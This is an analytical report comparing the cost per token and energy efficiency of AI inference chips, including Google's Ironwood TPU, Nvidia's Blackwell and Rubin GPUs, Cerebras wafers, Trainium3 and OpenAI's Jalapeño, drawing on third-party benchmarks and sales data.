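Until September 2026, there was little outside evidence on Ironwood's costs. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google did not submit the chip to version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark. Ibarra and colleagues then published the first third-party results. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model, in FP8 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Each chip handled both prefill and decode, and none used speculative decoding.

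| | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's hourly cost per chip* | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| **At 20 tokens/s per user** | | | |
| Tokens/s per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens* | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Mean time to first token | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| **At 100 tokens/s per user** | | | |
| Tokens/s per chip* | 1,860 | 2,170 | 2,270 |
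| Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

Rows with an asterisk are calculated by dividing the published figures. Costs are per million tokens, counting input and output together. Since there are about eight input tokens for each output token, a million output tokens, along with their input, cost roughly nine times as much, or $1.63 on Ironwood at the higher speed.

At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. At 100 tokens per second per user, it cost 19% less per token than the B200 and 34% less than the B300.

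Ironwood's large lead at 20 tokens per second comes with a wait for the first token more than twice as long as on the B300. Ibarra and colleagues also compare the chips by total response time, which includes that wait. At a median response time of 20 seconds, Ironwood costs $0.098 per million tokens and the B200 costs $0.106, a difference of only 8%. At around 30 seconds, the B200 is cheaper.

The 96% figure is less meaningful than it looks. The B300 costs 31% more per hour than the B200, and its main advantages are more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic. An FP8 test with fairly short prompts benefits from neither, so the two GPUs produced almost exactly the same number of tokens. The B200 is the better baseline because a buyer with this workload would choose it.

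### Price and productivity

An advantage in tokens per dollar is the product of two ratios, tokens per chip and hourly cost:

tokens per dollar ratio = (tokens per chip, Ironwood ÷ GPU) × (hourly cost, GPU ÷ Ironwood)

At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood's tokens per dollar were 1.05 × 1.43 = 1.50 times the B200's. Ironwood produced 5% more tokens per chip, and its lower price accounts for nearly all the rest of the advantage.

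At 100 tokens per second, the ratio is 0.86 × 1.43 = 1.23. Ironwood produced 14% fewer tokens than the B200 here, so its lower cost per token came entirely from its lower price. Ibarra and colleagues say that the TPU doesn't outperform Nvidia's GPUs across most of the curve before accounting for cost.

Ironwood's effect on serving capacity depends on whether budget or chip supply is the limit. A company with a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of chips could buy 43% more Ironwoods than B200s and serve more tokens. If the company can't get more chips, replacing each B200 with an Ironwood raises capacity by 5% at the low speed and reduces it by 14% at the high speed.

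### How much of the price is Nvidia's profit

Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* gives Nvidia's gross margin as 75%, so each dollar of sales contains about 75 cents of gross profit. A B200 costs its owner $0.52 an hour more than an Ironwood. If 40% of the B200's hourly cost goes to Nvidia, the gross profit in that share already equals the whole gap:

0.75 × 0.40 × $1.73 = $0.52

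The true share is probably higher. Longport reports that Anthropic bought about 400,000 Ironwood chips for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to $0.57 an hour, which leaves $0.64 of the buyer's $1.21 for hosting, power and financing. If those costs are about the same for a B200, its hardware accounts for $1.09 an hour, or 63% of the total. Some of that money goes to server makers and other suppliers, but Nvidia's profit could still explain the gap even if the chips cost the same to make.

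Ironwood's price also includes profits for Google and for Broadcom, which supplies the finished racks, but these are evidently smaller. AlgeriaTech's *The Chip That Breaks the 4,600 Teraflop Barrier* cites an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that Ironwood costs Google 44% less to own than a GB200, and outside customers about 30% less. In the September figures, the discount for buyers is almost the same, at 30% relative to the B200.

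A price advantage of this kind can disappear if Nvidia offers a discount. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet, before deploying any TPUs, because it had the option of buying them. A 30% discount would reduce the B200's cost from $1.73 to $1.21 an hour, the same as Ironwood's. Ironwood would then lead by only 5% at 20 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, the B200 would be cheaper, at $0.155 per million tokens against Ironwood's $0.181.

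### FP4, whole racks and the November results

The September test used FP8, which suits Ironwood because the chip has no native FP4 support. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia keeps its lead when its GPUs run FP4, though with some loss of accuracy.

On SemiAnalysis' live page, a B200 in FP4 costs $0.044 per million tokens, about a quarter of Ironwood's $0.181 for the same model, speed and token counts. The page uses speculative decoding where it is available, so the number format explains only part of the difference. Newer software explains another part, since the B200's cost had fallen 38% from its September 18 result. That earlier result works out at $0.071, which is still well under half of Ironwood's cost.

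The test also left out Nvidia's rack-scale systems. When GB300 racks ran prefill and decode on separate chips and Ironwood didn't, the GB300 delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar at medium response times, but the two were close at short and long response times. Ibarra and colleagues used Google's internal cost for at least part of this comparison, so a buyer of TPUs might face a larger gap. They expected Ironwood to catch up once Google released its software for separating the two stages.

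In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported results on replayed coding agents for four models, with that software now available for at least one of them.

| Model | Format on Ironwood | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8, separate prefill and decode | Ahead of GB300 in FP8 at every speed, about level with GB300 in FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8, behind Nvidia in FP4 |
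| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, competitive with GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive |

These results are better for Ironwood than September's, and the Qwen3.5 result matters most because it removes both earlier objections. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia assigned a team to work nights and weekends on a reply. Nvidia's first new GB300 submission in FP4 was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood in FP8 over most of the curve. This figure doesn't fit well with "about level" and may refer to a different set of runs. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work.

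SemiAnalysis has some stake in this comparison. It names itself among the groups improving TPU software, and it sells estimates of TPU shipments and costs. The hourly costs behind all these ratios also come from SemiAnalysis. RadixArk and Inferact, which build the TPU's serving software, submitted two of the four November results. Still, Nvidia has good reason to submit better runs to the same benchmark, so an unfair software gap shouldn't last long.

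#### The choice of model

Ironwood's performance also depends on whether a model's dimensions suit its 256 × 256 arrays. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns against judging TPUs by GPT-OSS-120B, whose attention heads are only 64 numbers wide. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this width limits the attention multiplications to 25% of the array's capacity. The same width causes almost no loss of performance on a GPU.

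Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new PyTorch-based serving software and spent hundreds of engineering hours on tuning. One change to the KV cache layout doubled the usable cache space and raised throughput by 16.5% at 128 simultaneous requests. Cost per token excludes this labor. The omission hardly matters for Anthropic, which has more than a million TPUs on order, but a small company with an unusual model might spend more on engineers than it saves on chips.

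### Rental prices and the older TPU v6e

Artificial Analysis had earlier found the opposite for Google's previous TPU, the v6e. Diakov, writing for the website AIgazine before Ironwood was widely available, reports its costs per million input and output tokens for Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens per second per user:

- $1.06 on Nvidia's H100
- $2.24 on AMD's MI300X
- $5.13 on the TPU v6e

These are rental costs. Artificial Analysis' *System Load Test (AA-SLT) Methodology* describes the procedure, in which each request has 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens and the number of simultaneous requests rises every three minutes until total throughput stops growing.

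Hourly price can't explain this result. The TPU rented for $2.70 an hour, so at $5.13 per million tokens it produced about 146 tokens per second. Diakov says the other chips had higher hourly prices, so an H100 had to produce at least 4.8 times as many tokens per hour to reach $1.06 per million. According to Spheron, a three-year commitment cuts the TPU's price to $1.22 an hour, but even then a million tokens would cost $2.32.

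The v6e has 32 GB of memory, about a sixth of Ironwood's, so Llama's 16-bit weights alone would fill more than four chips. The software was also immature. The serving program, vLLM, limited the TPU test to Llama, while Nvidia and AMD chips ran several other models.

Trelis found a similar gap in a small test of Google's Gemma 27B, where eight v6e TPUs cost $2.85 per million tokens and a single H200 cost $0.57. But the test ran only eight requests at once, one per TPU, so it mostly measured idle hardware. The token costs and rental prices imply that the eight TPUs together produced only about 8% more tokens per hour than the H200, at 5.4 times the hourly price.

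The v6e results don't contradict the Ironwood test, because they are for a much smaller chip with older software, at prices that include the cloud provider's margin. They do show how poor a deal a renter can get on a chip that its owner uses profitably.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to a different measure, the number of coding agents a system can serve per megawatt. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) covers only Nvidia and AMD, and the firm's planned additions include rental cost per agent and total cost of ownership.

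### Trainium, MTIA and the next GPU

Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports that Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to the AgentX coding-agent benchmark on November 25. In those results, Trainium3 achieved up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, B300 and MI355X. The results are a preview from the chip's maker, and the 2.28 figure is for the best point on the curve.

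Trainium3 has 61% of the B300's memory bandwidth. If both chips used the same share of their bandwidth in decode, Trainium3 would have to cost about $0.61 an hour, or 27% as much as the B300, to produce 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar. That seems very low for a chip with 144 GB of HBM. More likely, Amazon's software also used the hardware better than Nvidia's did at that particular speed, and Nvidia could reduce that advantage with better software.

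By a similar calculation, Meta's second-generation MTIA, which has a fortieth of a B200's memory bandwidth, would have to cost about 4 cents an hour to match the B200's decode cost. That comes to $1,900 over five years for the chip, hosting and electricity. The newer MTIA chips have HBM and should do far better, but InferenceX doesn't list them. While Meta keeps the chips for itself, only its own cost matters.

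Neither Ironwood's results nor Trainium3's include a comparison with Rubin, the GPU both will increasingly compete with. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, claims that token costs for coding agents are up to 35 times lower on a Vera Rubin rack than on a GB300 rack. Nvidia made the measurements itself, on real hardware.

Rubin's memory bandwidth and FP4 speed are only about three times a B300's, so most of the factor of 35 must come from other sources, such as software or the per-user speed at which Nvidia made the comparison. That speed can greatly affect the result. Xie and colleagues found that a GB300 rack had 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user and 100 times at 120. A much smaller gain than 35 would still change the ranking. If Rubin costs a third as much per token as the GB300 at ordinary speeds, it is cheaper than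 Trainium3 at its best.

### What a Cerebras system costs

Cerebras's wafer-based systems cost much more per system. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3, including its separate memory server, cost about $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025.

The processor is a small part of the system's cost. TSMC charges around $20,000 for the wafer, and the modules that deliver 25 kW of power to it cost nearly as much. Custom masks, cooling and assembly add to the total. The cooling system also needs colder water than an Nvidia rack, which raises the cost of the building.

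Customers pay more than the cost of the parts. Xie and colleagues treat one wafer as roughly equivalent to $1 million of other hardware, such as 16 Nvidia GPUs or about 50 Groq LPUs. At those prices, holding Kimi K2.6 takes about $12 million of wafers or about $20 million of LPUs. A rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million and can hold the model with most of its memory free.

They also estimate that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks. The table shows what each purchase provides.

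| | 24 CS-3 systems | 5 GB300 NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 1.06 TB | 100 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 504 PB/s | 2.9 PB/s |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 374 PFLOP/s | 900 PFLOP/s |
| FP4 arithmetic | none | 5,400 PFLOP/s |

For the same money, a buyer gets 175 times as much bandwidth from Cerebras as from GPUs, but only about a hundredth of the memory. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPUs are well ahead on total throughput.

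#### A rough cost per token

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras gives another estimate of the price. OpenAI committed to 750 MW of capacity, and Cerebras reported $24.6 billion of orders, nearly all from OpenAI. If each wafer uses 25 kW, 750 MW can power at most 30,000 systems, so each one brings in at least $820,000. Over four years that is $23.40 an hour, compared with $12.80 for the parts alone. The contract figure may include some of the rent and electricity, which OpenAI reimburses.

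The cost per token then depends on how many requests share the wafers. The next table assumes that the wafers serve as many requests at once as fit in memory, and that every user gets 981 tokens per second, Cerebras's measured speed on Kimi K2.6.

| Wafers | Requests at once | Cost per million output tokens, parts only | At the OpenAI contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | $44 | $80 |
| 12 | 10 (88,000 tokens each) | $4.40 | $8.00 |
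| 12 | 100 (8,500 tokens each) | $0.44 | $0.80 |
| 24 | 200 (88,000 tokens each) | $0.44 | $0.80 |

The real costs will be higher, because these leave out prefill and assume that a full system is as fast as one under test. The speed assumption is especially doubtful for the last row, because attention over 88,000 tokens takes so much arithmetic that 200 such requests would use about 40% of the wafers' theoretical maximum.

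Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack generates 400,000 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, at 35 tokens per second per user. If each GPU costs as much as a B200, that is about $0.09 per million output tokens. Twelve wafers fully loaded with short requests would cost about nine times as much per token and serve each user 28 times as fast.

The table's main result is that the cost per token varies widely with the size of the installation. For coding agents, doubling the number of wafers could reduce the cost per million tokens from $8.00 to as little as $0.80. A company as large as OpenAI has enough traffic to fill a large installation, so it could pay much less per token than a buyer running the smallest possible system.

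### What buyers pay for speed

Cerebras doesn't have to match a GPU's cost per token if customers pay more for faster answers. Xie and colleagues report that the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, and that it later slowed from about 100 tokens per second to 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed. They believe fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product.

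The Ironwood test supports that belief. A fivefold increase in speed, from 20 to 100 tokens per second per user, multiplied the cost per token by 4.1 on the B200 and by 5 on Ironwood. If Opus behaved the same way, serving it 2.5 times as fast would cost Anthropic about 2.5 times as much per token, and the rest of the sixfold price would be extra margin. But Opus is probably a much larger model than Qwen3.5, and its cost may rise more steeply with speed.

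Nvidia assumes a price of $45 per million tokens for a premium service on its Groq racks. At that price, even the $8.00 estimate for agents on twelve wafers leaves more than enough to cover prefill, idle time and profit. The wafers can therefore be a good investment for a provider even though they produce far fewer tokens per dollar than GPUs. If enough customers pay for speed, providers will spend more of their budgets on such chips, and the same total spending will produce fewer tokens.

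## Tokens per watt compared with GPUs

Most of Ironwood's cost advantage over Nvidia's B200 comes from its lower price. Tokens per watt excludes price, so a chip can lead on this measure only through better hardware or software. The choice of equipment included in the power figure can also change the result by a factor of two or more.

### Power at the chip, the server and the site

One watt is one joule per second, so

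tokens per joule = tokens per second ÷ watts

A system that produces one token per joule produces a million tokens per second per megawatt.

Spheron puts the draw of a server with eight H100s at about 10 kW. At their full 700 W rating, the GPUs account for 5.6 kW of that. The rest goes to host processors, memory, network switches, fans and losses in the power supplies. The building then needs more power for cooling and distribution. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power of its computers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness*, modern liquid-cooled sites push toward 1.1 or less, while a PUE of 1.5 means that overhead adds half as much again. Suppose the server produces 10,000 tokens per second:

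| What the power figure covers | Power | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | 5.6 kW | 1.79 |
| Whole server | 10 kW | 1.00 |
| Site with a PUE of 1.1 | 11 kW | 0.91 |
| Site with a PUE of 1.5 | 15 kW | 0.67 |

SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* explains that InferenceX divides token throughput by the power an operator reserves, including overheads. On-chip sensors instead measure the electricity the chips use, and SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two figures are not interchangeable.

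When a system runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, its tokens per megawatt also depend on which GPUs are counted. InferenceX has divided output tokens by the power of the decode GPUs alone, while the cloud provider CoreWeave included the prefill GPUs too. If a system has equal numbers of both, the first method gives twice as many tokens per megawatt.

Idle time matters as well. If a chip is busy for a share *u* of the time, its energy use is

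joules per token = (*u* × busy power + (1 − *u*) × idle power) ÷ (*u* × tokens per second when busy)

An H100 that draws 55% of its rated power in decode and 20% when idle uses 36% more energy per token when it is busy half the time than when it is always busy. A Cerebras wafer, which draws 100% in decode and 80% when idle, uses 80% more. But if reserved power limits capacity, both systems lose half their output, because the site has to keep that power available for them even when they are idle. High idle power then raises the electricity bill without further reducing serving capacity.

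### A study of eight platforms

Those power shares come from Golden and colleagues, who compared five specialized accelerators with Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. The five were Cerebras's CS-3, SambaNova's SN-40, the first Groq chip, Intel's first Gaudi and Google's TPU v5e. SambaNova's chips can rearrange their compute and memory units to suit a model. The researchers measured power on SambaNova's older SN-30, the only version they had, and did not measure the TPU's power.

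In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, every platform drew 75–100% of its rated power during prefill, but decode and idle power varied much more.

| Platform | Decode, share of rated power | Idle, share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 50–60% | 20% |
| AMD MI300X | 80% | 20% |
| Intel Gaudi 1 | 45–60% | 30% |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 75% | 40% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 100% | 80% |

The study's summary says that Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi have "10-60% higher idle power" than GPUs. These figures are percentage points of rated power, so the Cerebras wafer idles at four times the share of its rated power that a GPU does. The GPU readings came from sensors on the chips, while the Cerebras and SambaNova readings came from the units that supply power to the whole system, so some of the wafer's idle power may go to pumps and power supplies.

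Golden and colleagues calculate that a CS-3 that is busy 34% of the time uses the same energy per token as a cluster of 32 H100s. If the GPUs are always busy, the formula above implies that a fully busy CS-3 needs about 40% of their energy per token. For a small model, though, comparing against 32 GPUs favors the CS-3. On Llama 3.1 8B with few requests, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as the H100 baseline. If that baseline was a single GPU, the CS-3 used about 15 times as much energy per token.

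#### Larger models

The study models each chip's energy use for Llama 3.1 70B rather than measuring it, and plots energy per token as curves. With 128,000 tokens of context, Cerebras offers the best trade-off between energy and latency at small batch sizes. The MI300X, H100, TPU and SambaNova chips do better as batches grow, and they overtake Cerebras at smaller batch sizes in prefill than in decode.

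The prefill part of this result is doubtful because the study uses advertised speeds that overstate dense 16-bit performance, by a factor of eight for the Cerebras CS-3 (125 PFLOP/s) and two for the H100 (1,979 TFLOP/s). Golden and colleagues conclude from these ratings that a CS-3 needs 0.54 times as much power as H100s with the same arithmetic speed. With dense 16-bit speeds for both, the ratio becomes 0.54 × 8 ÷ 2, or about 2.2, so the CS-3 needs more than twice the power.

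The study also reports that moving a byte 161 mm across the wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than moving it between H100s, and 2.74 times less than between Groq chips. Together these ratios imply that an H100 link uses about 12,600 times as much energy per byte as a Groq link, which isn't believable for two electrical connections between chips. The study's printed energy formula also divides power by time instead of multiplying them. Keeping data on one piece of silicon certainly saves energy, but these ratios don't reliably show how much.

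The study's ranking mostly doesn't apply to today's trillion-parameter models. Its GPUs are two or more generations old, and its power readings come from a model less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6. In the study's modeling of Llama 3.1 405B, the H100 and MI300X already share the best trade-offs with the CS-3, even with a single request. The CS-3's high idle and decode power are still relevant because Cerebras still runs that system in service.

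### Cooling a Cerebras wafer

A WSE-3 turns 25 kW of electricity into heat on 462 cm² of silicon. Xie and colleagues explain that Cerebras ruled out air cooling because a vapor chamber wide enough for the wafer would dry out. A vapor chamber is a flat heat spreader in which liquid evaporates at the hot spots and flows back through a wick, and on a wafer the liquid would have too far to flow.

The CS-3 pushes about 100 liters of coolant per minute through a copper plate on the wafer. That is 4 liters per minute for each kilowatt, compared with 1.5 in Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72. If the coolant behaves like water, it warms by 3.6 °C as it passes the wafer, compared with 9.6 °C in the Nvidia design. The higher flow keeps the silicon cool but requires larger pumps and pipes.

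Cerebras's wafers also need colder coolant than Nvidia's racks. At Cerebras's site in Oklahoma, a refrigeration plant chills water to 5 °C, which reaches the wafers at about 21 °C after a heat exchanger. Nvidia allows coolant at up to 45 °C in its racks, so operators can often cool it with outside air alone.

The Oklahoma plant has 6,000 tons of cooling capacity, so it can remove about 21 MW of heat, enough for about 840 wafers. If it uses one unit of electricity to remove five units of heat (a reasonable assumption for a large chiller), cooling adds 5 kW per wafer. That brings the PUE to 1.2 before counting pumps and electrical losses. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need only 1.5–1.7 liters of coolant per minute per kilowatt, which would let Cerebras use more standard equipment.

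#### Tokens per joule on the wafer

Limited memory is a bigger handicap for the wafers than cooling. A megawatt can power 40 wafers with a total of 1.8 TB of SRAM, or about 710 B300s with a total of 206 TB of HBM, so the GPUs can serve many more users with each read of the weights.

Twelve Cerebras wafers running Kimi K2.6 can hold about 100 requests of 8,500 tokens each. At Cerebras's measured speed of 981 tokens per second per request, they would produce 0.33 output tokens per joule of wafer power. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces 400,000 tokens per second, or 4.6 per joule of GPU power. That is 14 times as many per joule, although each user gets only 35 tokens per second. A larger group of wafers would produce more tokens per joule because it could hold more requests. But even with every arithmetic unit busy, a wafer could decode at most about 4.7 tokens per joule on this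 workload. That limit excludes prefill, which the GPU estimate includes.

### Rubin against Blackwell

Specialized chips have to compete with GPUs that are improving quickly. Nvidia reports that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 NVL72 rack at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia measured this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX's replayed coding sessions, and marked the result as pending review by SemiAnalysis.

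The speed chosen for the comparison can greatly inflate such a ratio, as with Nvidia's claim for its Groq racks, because an older system near its top speed serves very few users but still needs nearly as much reserved power. In one example from SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a GPU's total throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

The best public evidence on lower speeds comes from CoreWeave, which tested an engineering sample of Rubin on DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. CoreWeave advertised a tenfold gain per megawatt, but over a GB200 running 2025 software. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, compared the same Rubin results with a GB300 running the software of July 2026:

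| Speed for each user | Rubin's throughput per megawatt relative to GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens/s | Nearly 2 times |
| About 200 tokens/s | About 4 times |
| 300 tokens/s | 5.4 times |
| 350 tokens/s | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

At 300 tokens per second, the GB300 was at the last point on its curve. The ratio had been falling above 200 tokens per second, and it rose again only because the older system's performance collapsed.

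A factor of two at ordinary speeds is roughly what one would expect, since Rubin has 1.7 to 2.1 times the B300's memory bandwidth per watt. At 160 tokens per second, the R1 figures imply a lead of about 3, a tenth of what Nvidia claims at that speed. Nvidia's test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is larger than R1, and coding sessions with much longer contexts, so the GB300 was presumably much nearer its limit.

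SemiAnalysis has since published its own article on Rubin and coding agents, with "67x better Performance per Dollar" in the title. That figure is a gain per dollar, and the title doesn't name the baseline, so it doesn't confirm the 30-fold gain per megawatt. It must also describe an extreme case. Ibarra and colleagues put the hourly cost of a Rubin GPU at $3.57, against $2.36 for a GB300, so if the GB300 is the baseline, each Rubin GPU would have to produce about 100 times as many tokens to achieve a 67-fold gain per dollar.

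Nvidia's comparisons with older GPUs vary just as widely. It credits the GB300 with 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 40 times on DeepSeek R1 and about 80 times on Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues note that developers had put little work into tuning Kimi K3 for H200-generation GPUs, so part of the 80-fold gain comes from this lack of tuning.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

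The strongest per-watt results for a specialized chip come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI ran three models with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, without speculative decoding, and divided throughput by each chip's rated power.

| Model | GPU baseline | Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput | Lead at the GPU's highest speed |
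|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 54 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 104 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 56 times |

On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's peak throughput was 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt, 1.7 times the GB300's 11,781. In the same test, at 169 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño's throughput fell to 12,258 and the GB300's to 118, a ratio of 104.

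These figures cover chip power only. Jalapeño is rated at 700 W but drew at most 550 W in the tests. If the GB300 drew 60% of its rated power, as older Nvidia GPUs do in decode, Jalapeño's 1.7-fold lead would shrink to about 1.3-fold when based on actual power draw. If the GB300 drew 80%, the lead would stay the same.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that the chip also beats Blackwell almost everywhere per megawatt of utility power, even when the GPUs use speculative decoding. They watched the runs in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the data, and there were no coding-agent results. They consider Blackwell an unfair baseline because Jalapeño has newer HBM4 memory, as Rubin does.

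Jalapeño's hardware advantage is smaller against Rubin. The revised version of Jalapeño does 13.4 PFLOP/s in four-bit arithmetic. One of Rubin's two compute dies, made on the same 3-nanometer process, does 17.5 PFLOP/s in dense arithmetic and is rated at 900–1,150 W. (The whole GPU does 35 PFLOP/s in dense arithmetic, less than the 50 Nvidia advertises.) Jalapeño does 1 to 1.3 times as much arithmetic per watt as Rubin. Its lead in memory bandwidth is larger, with 15.4 TB/s giving it 1.8 to 2.3 times Rubin's bandwidth per watt.

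Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño produces more output tokens per megawatt without speculative decoding than Rubin did with it in CoreWeave's test. Speculative decoding could widen that lead. But both chips were running early software, and Jalapeño's performance at some speeds had more than doubled within two weeks. Its advantage is clearest at high speed, where it reached 700 tokens per second for a single user on DeepSeek R1. Its designers kept each core close to its own part of the memory and cut the fixed delays that slow GPUs on small batches.

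### Google's, Amazon's and Meta's chips

Ironwood has 2.8 times the peak performance per watt of the TPU v5p in the same number format. However, xpu.pub finds that Ironwood needs about as much power as a Blackwell GPU for a similar FP8 speed.

The September test by Ibarra and colleagues allows a rough estimate of tokens per joule. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 input and output tokens per second. With a draw of about 1 kW, that is 9.4 tokens per joule at the chip. The B200 is rated at about 1 kW in an ordinary server and 1.2 kW in a GB200 rack, which gives 7.4 to 8.9 tokens per joule. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood gets 1.9 tokens per joule and the B200 gets 1.8 to 2.2. Ironwood therefore ranges from 14% behind the B200 to 26% ahead, and the uncertainty about power affects the comparison as much as the test results do.

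The company specifications used here don't list power ratings for Amazon's Trainium3 or Google's TPU 8i, but the chips' memory bandwidth can be used to calculate how much power they could draw and still match GPUs on bandwidth per watt. To match the B300, Trainium3 could draw at most about 860 W and the TPU 8i at most 1.5 kW. To match Rubin, the limits would be 400–510 W and 700–900 W respectively. Ibarra and colleagues expect the 8i to compete with Rubin racks, mainly because it adds native FP4.

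Despite its low power rating of 90 W, Meta's second-generation MTIA would use more energy per token in decode than a B300. It does slightly more eight-bit arithmetic per watt, but it has only about 2.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt, compared with 5.7 for the B300.

### How much comes from specialization

The comparisons above allow a rough division of the differences in tokens per watt:

| Cause | Approximate effect | Basis |
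|---|---|---|
| Specialized design | 0.9 to 1.3 times | Ironwood and B200, both in FP8 |
| Specialized design | 1 to 1.3 times in arithmetic, 1.8 to 2.3 times in bandwidth | Jalapeño and Rubin specifications |
| One GPU generation | Nearly 2 times | Rubin and GB300, up to 100 tokens/s per user |
| Number format | Up to 2 times | FP4 instead of FP8 |
| Software, with a small hardware change | About 3 times | GB200 in 2025 and GB300 in July 2026, near 150 tokens/s per user |

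These factors overlap, so multiplying the rows would overstate the total. For example, a narrower format helps only as much as the software can use it. On Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens per second per user, the B200's cost of $0.044 per million tokens in FP4 implies about 10,900 tokens per second. The September test, which used FP8 and no speculative decoding, produced about 2,170. Format and software together increased output about fivefold at the same rated power.

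The next reduction in number format will probably improve tokens per watt less than earlier ones did. Rubin can store weights in about 3.1 bits each, which would cut Kimi K3's weights from 1,488 GB to 1,094 GB. It still multiplies them in FP8, so the saving is mainly in weight traffic during small-batch decode. The loss of accuracy depends on how developers choose the stored values.

For ordinary serving, a well-designed specialized chip seems to produce one to two times as many tokens per watt as a GPU of the same generation. The gain can be much larger at several hundred tokens per second per user, where GPUs are inefficient or can't reach the required speed. The gain for ordinary serving is no larger than the improvement from one GPU generation to the next, so a chip that ships late can lose its advantage. Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's scheduled production to come at the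 end of 2027, more than a year after Nvidia began shipping Rubin.

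## How many specialized chips are installed and who can use them

OpenAI's Jalapeño produces more tokens per watt than Blackwell, but Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on the chip, only began shipping it this year. An efficient chip adds to serving capacity once companies have installed it in large numbers and have software that runs well on it. So far, the chips that meet both conditions are mainly Google's TPUs and, some way behind them, Amazon's Trainium.

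### Shares by designer

Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales measures computing power in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. An Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. The table gives sales in thousands of H100-equivalents, with each designer's share in brackets.

| Designer | 2023 | January–September 2024 | October–December 2025 |
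|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,096 (85%) | 2,086 (63%) | 2,960 (66%) |
| Google | 193 (15%) | 445 (13%) | 976 (22%) |
| AMD | – | 342 (10%) | 226 (5%) |
| Amazon | – | about 300 (9%) | 221 (5%) |
| Huawei | – | 135 (4%) | 132 (3%) |

The first two columns are sums of quarterly estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026, with Amazon's lowered to match a later correction. The last column comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same measure.

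Epoch's figures cover only Nvidia for most of 2022, and don't include AMD, Amazon and Huawei until 2024. Much of the apparent fall in Nvidia's share after 2023 therefore comes from counting more companies. Comparing only Google and Nvidia avoids this problem. Google's share of their combined sales rose from 15% in 2023 to 18% in the first nine months of 2024 and 25% at the end of 2025. Google and Amazon's joint share of all sales rose less, from 22% in 2024 to 27%, because Amazon's share shrank.

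Google's sales have since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Total computing power shipped was double the previous quarter's, while the number of chips rose 65%, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

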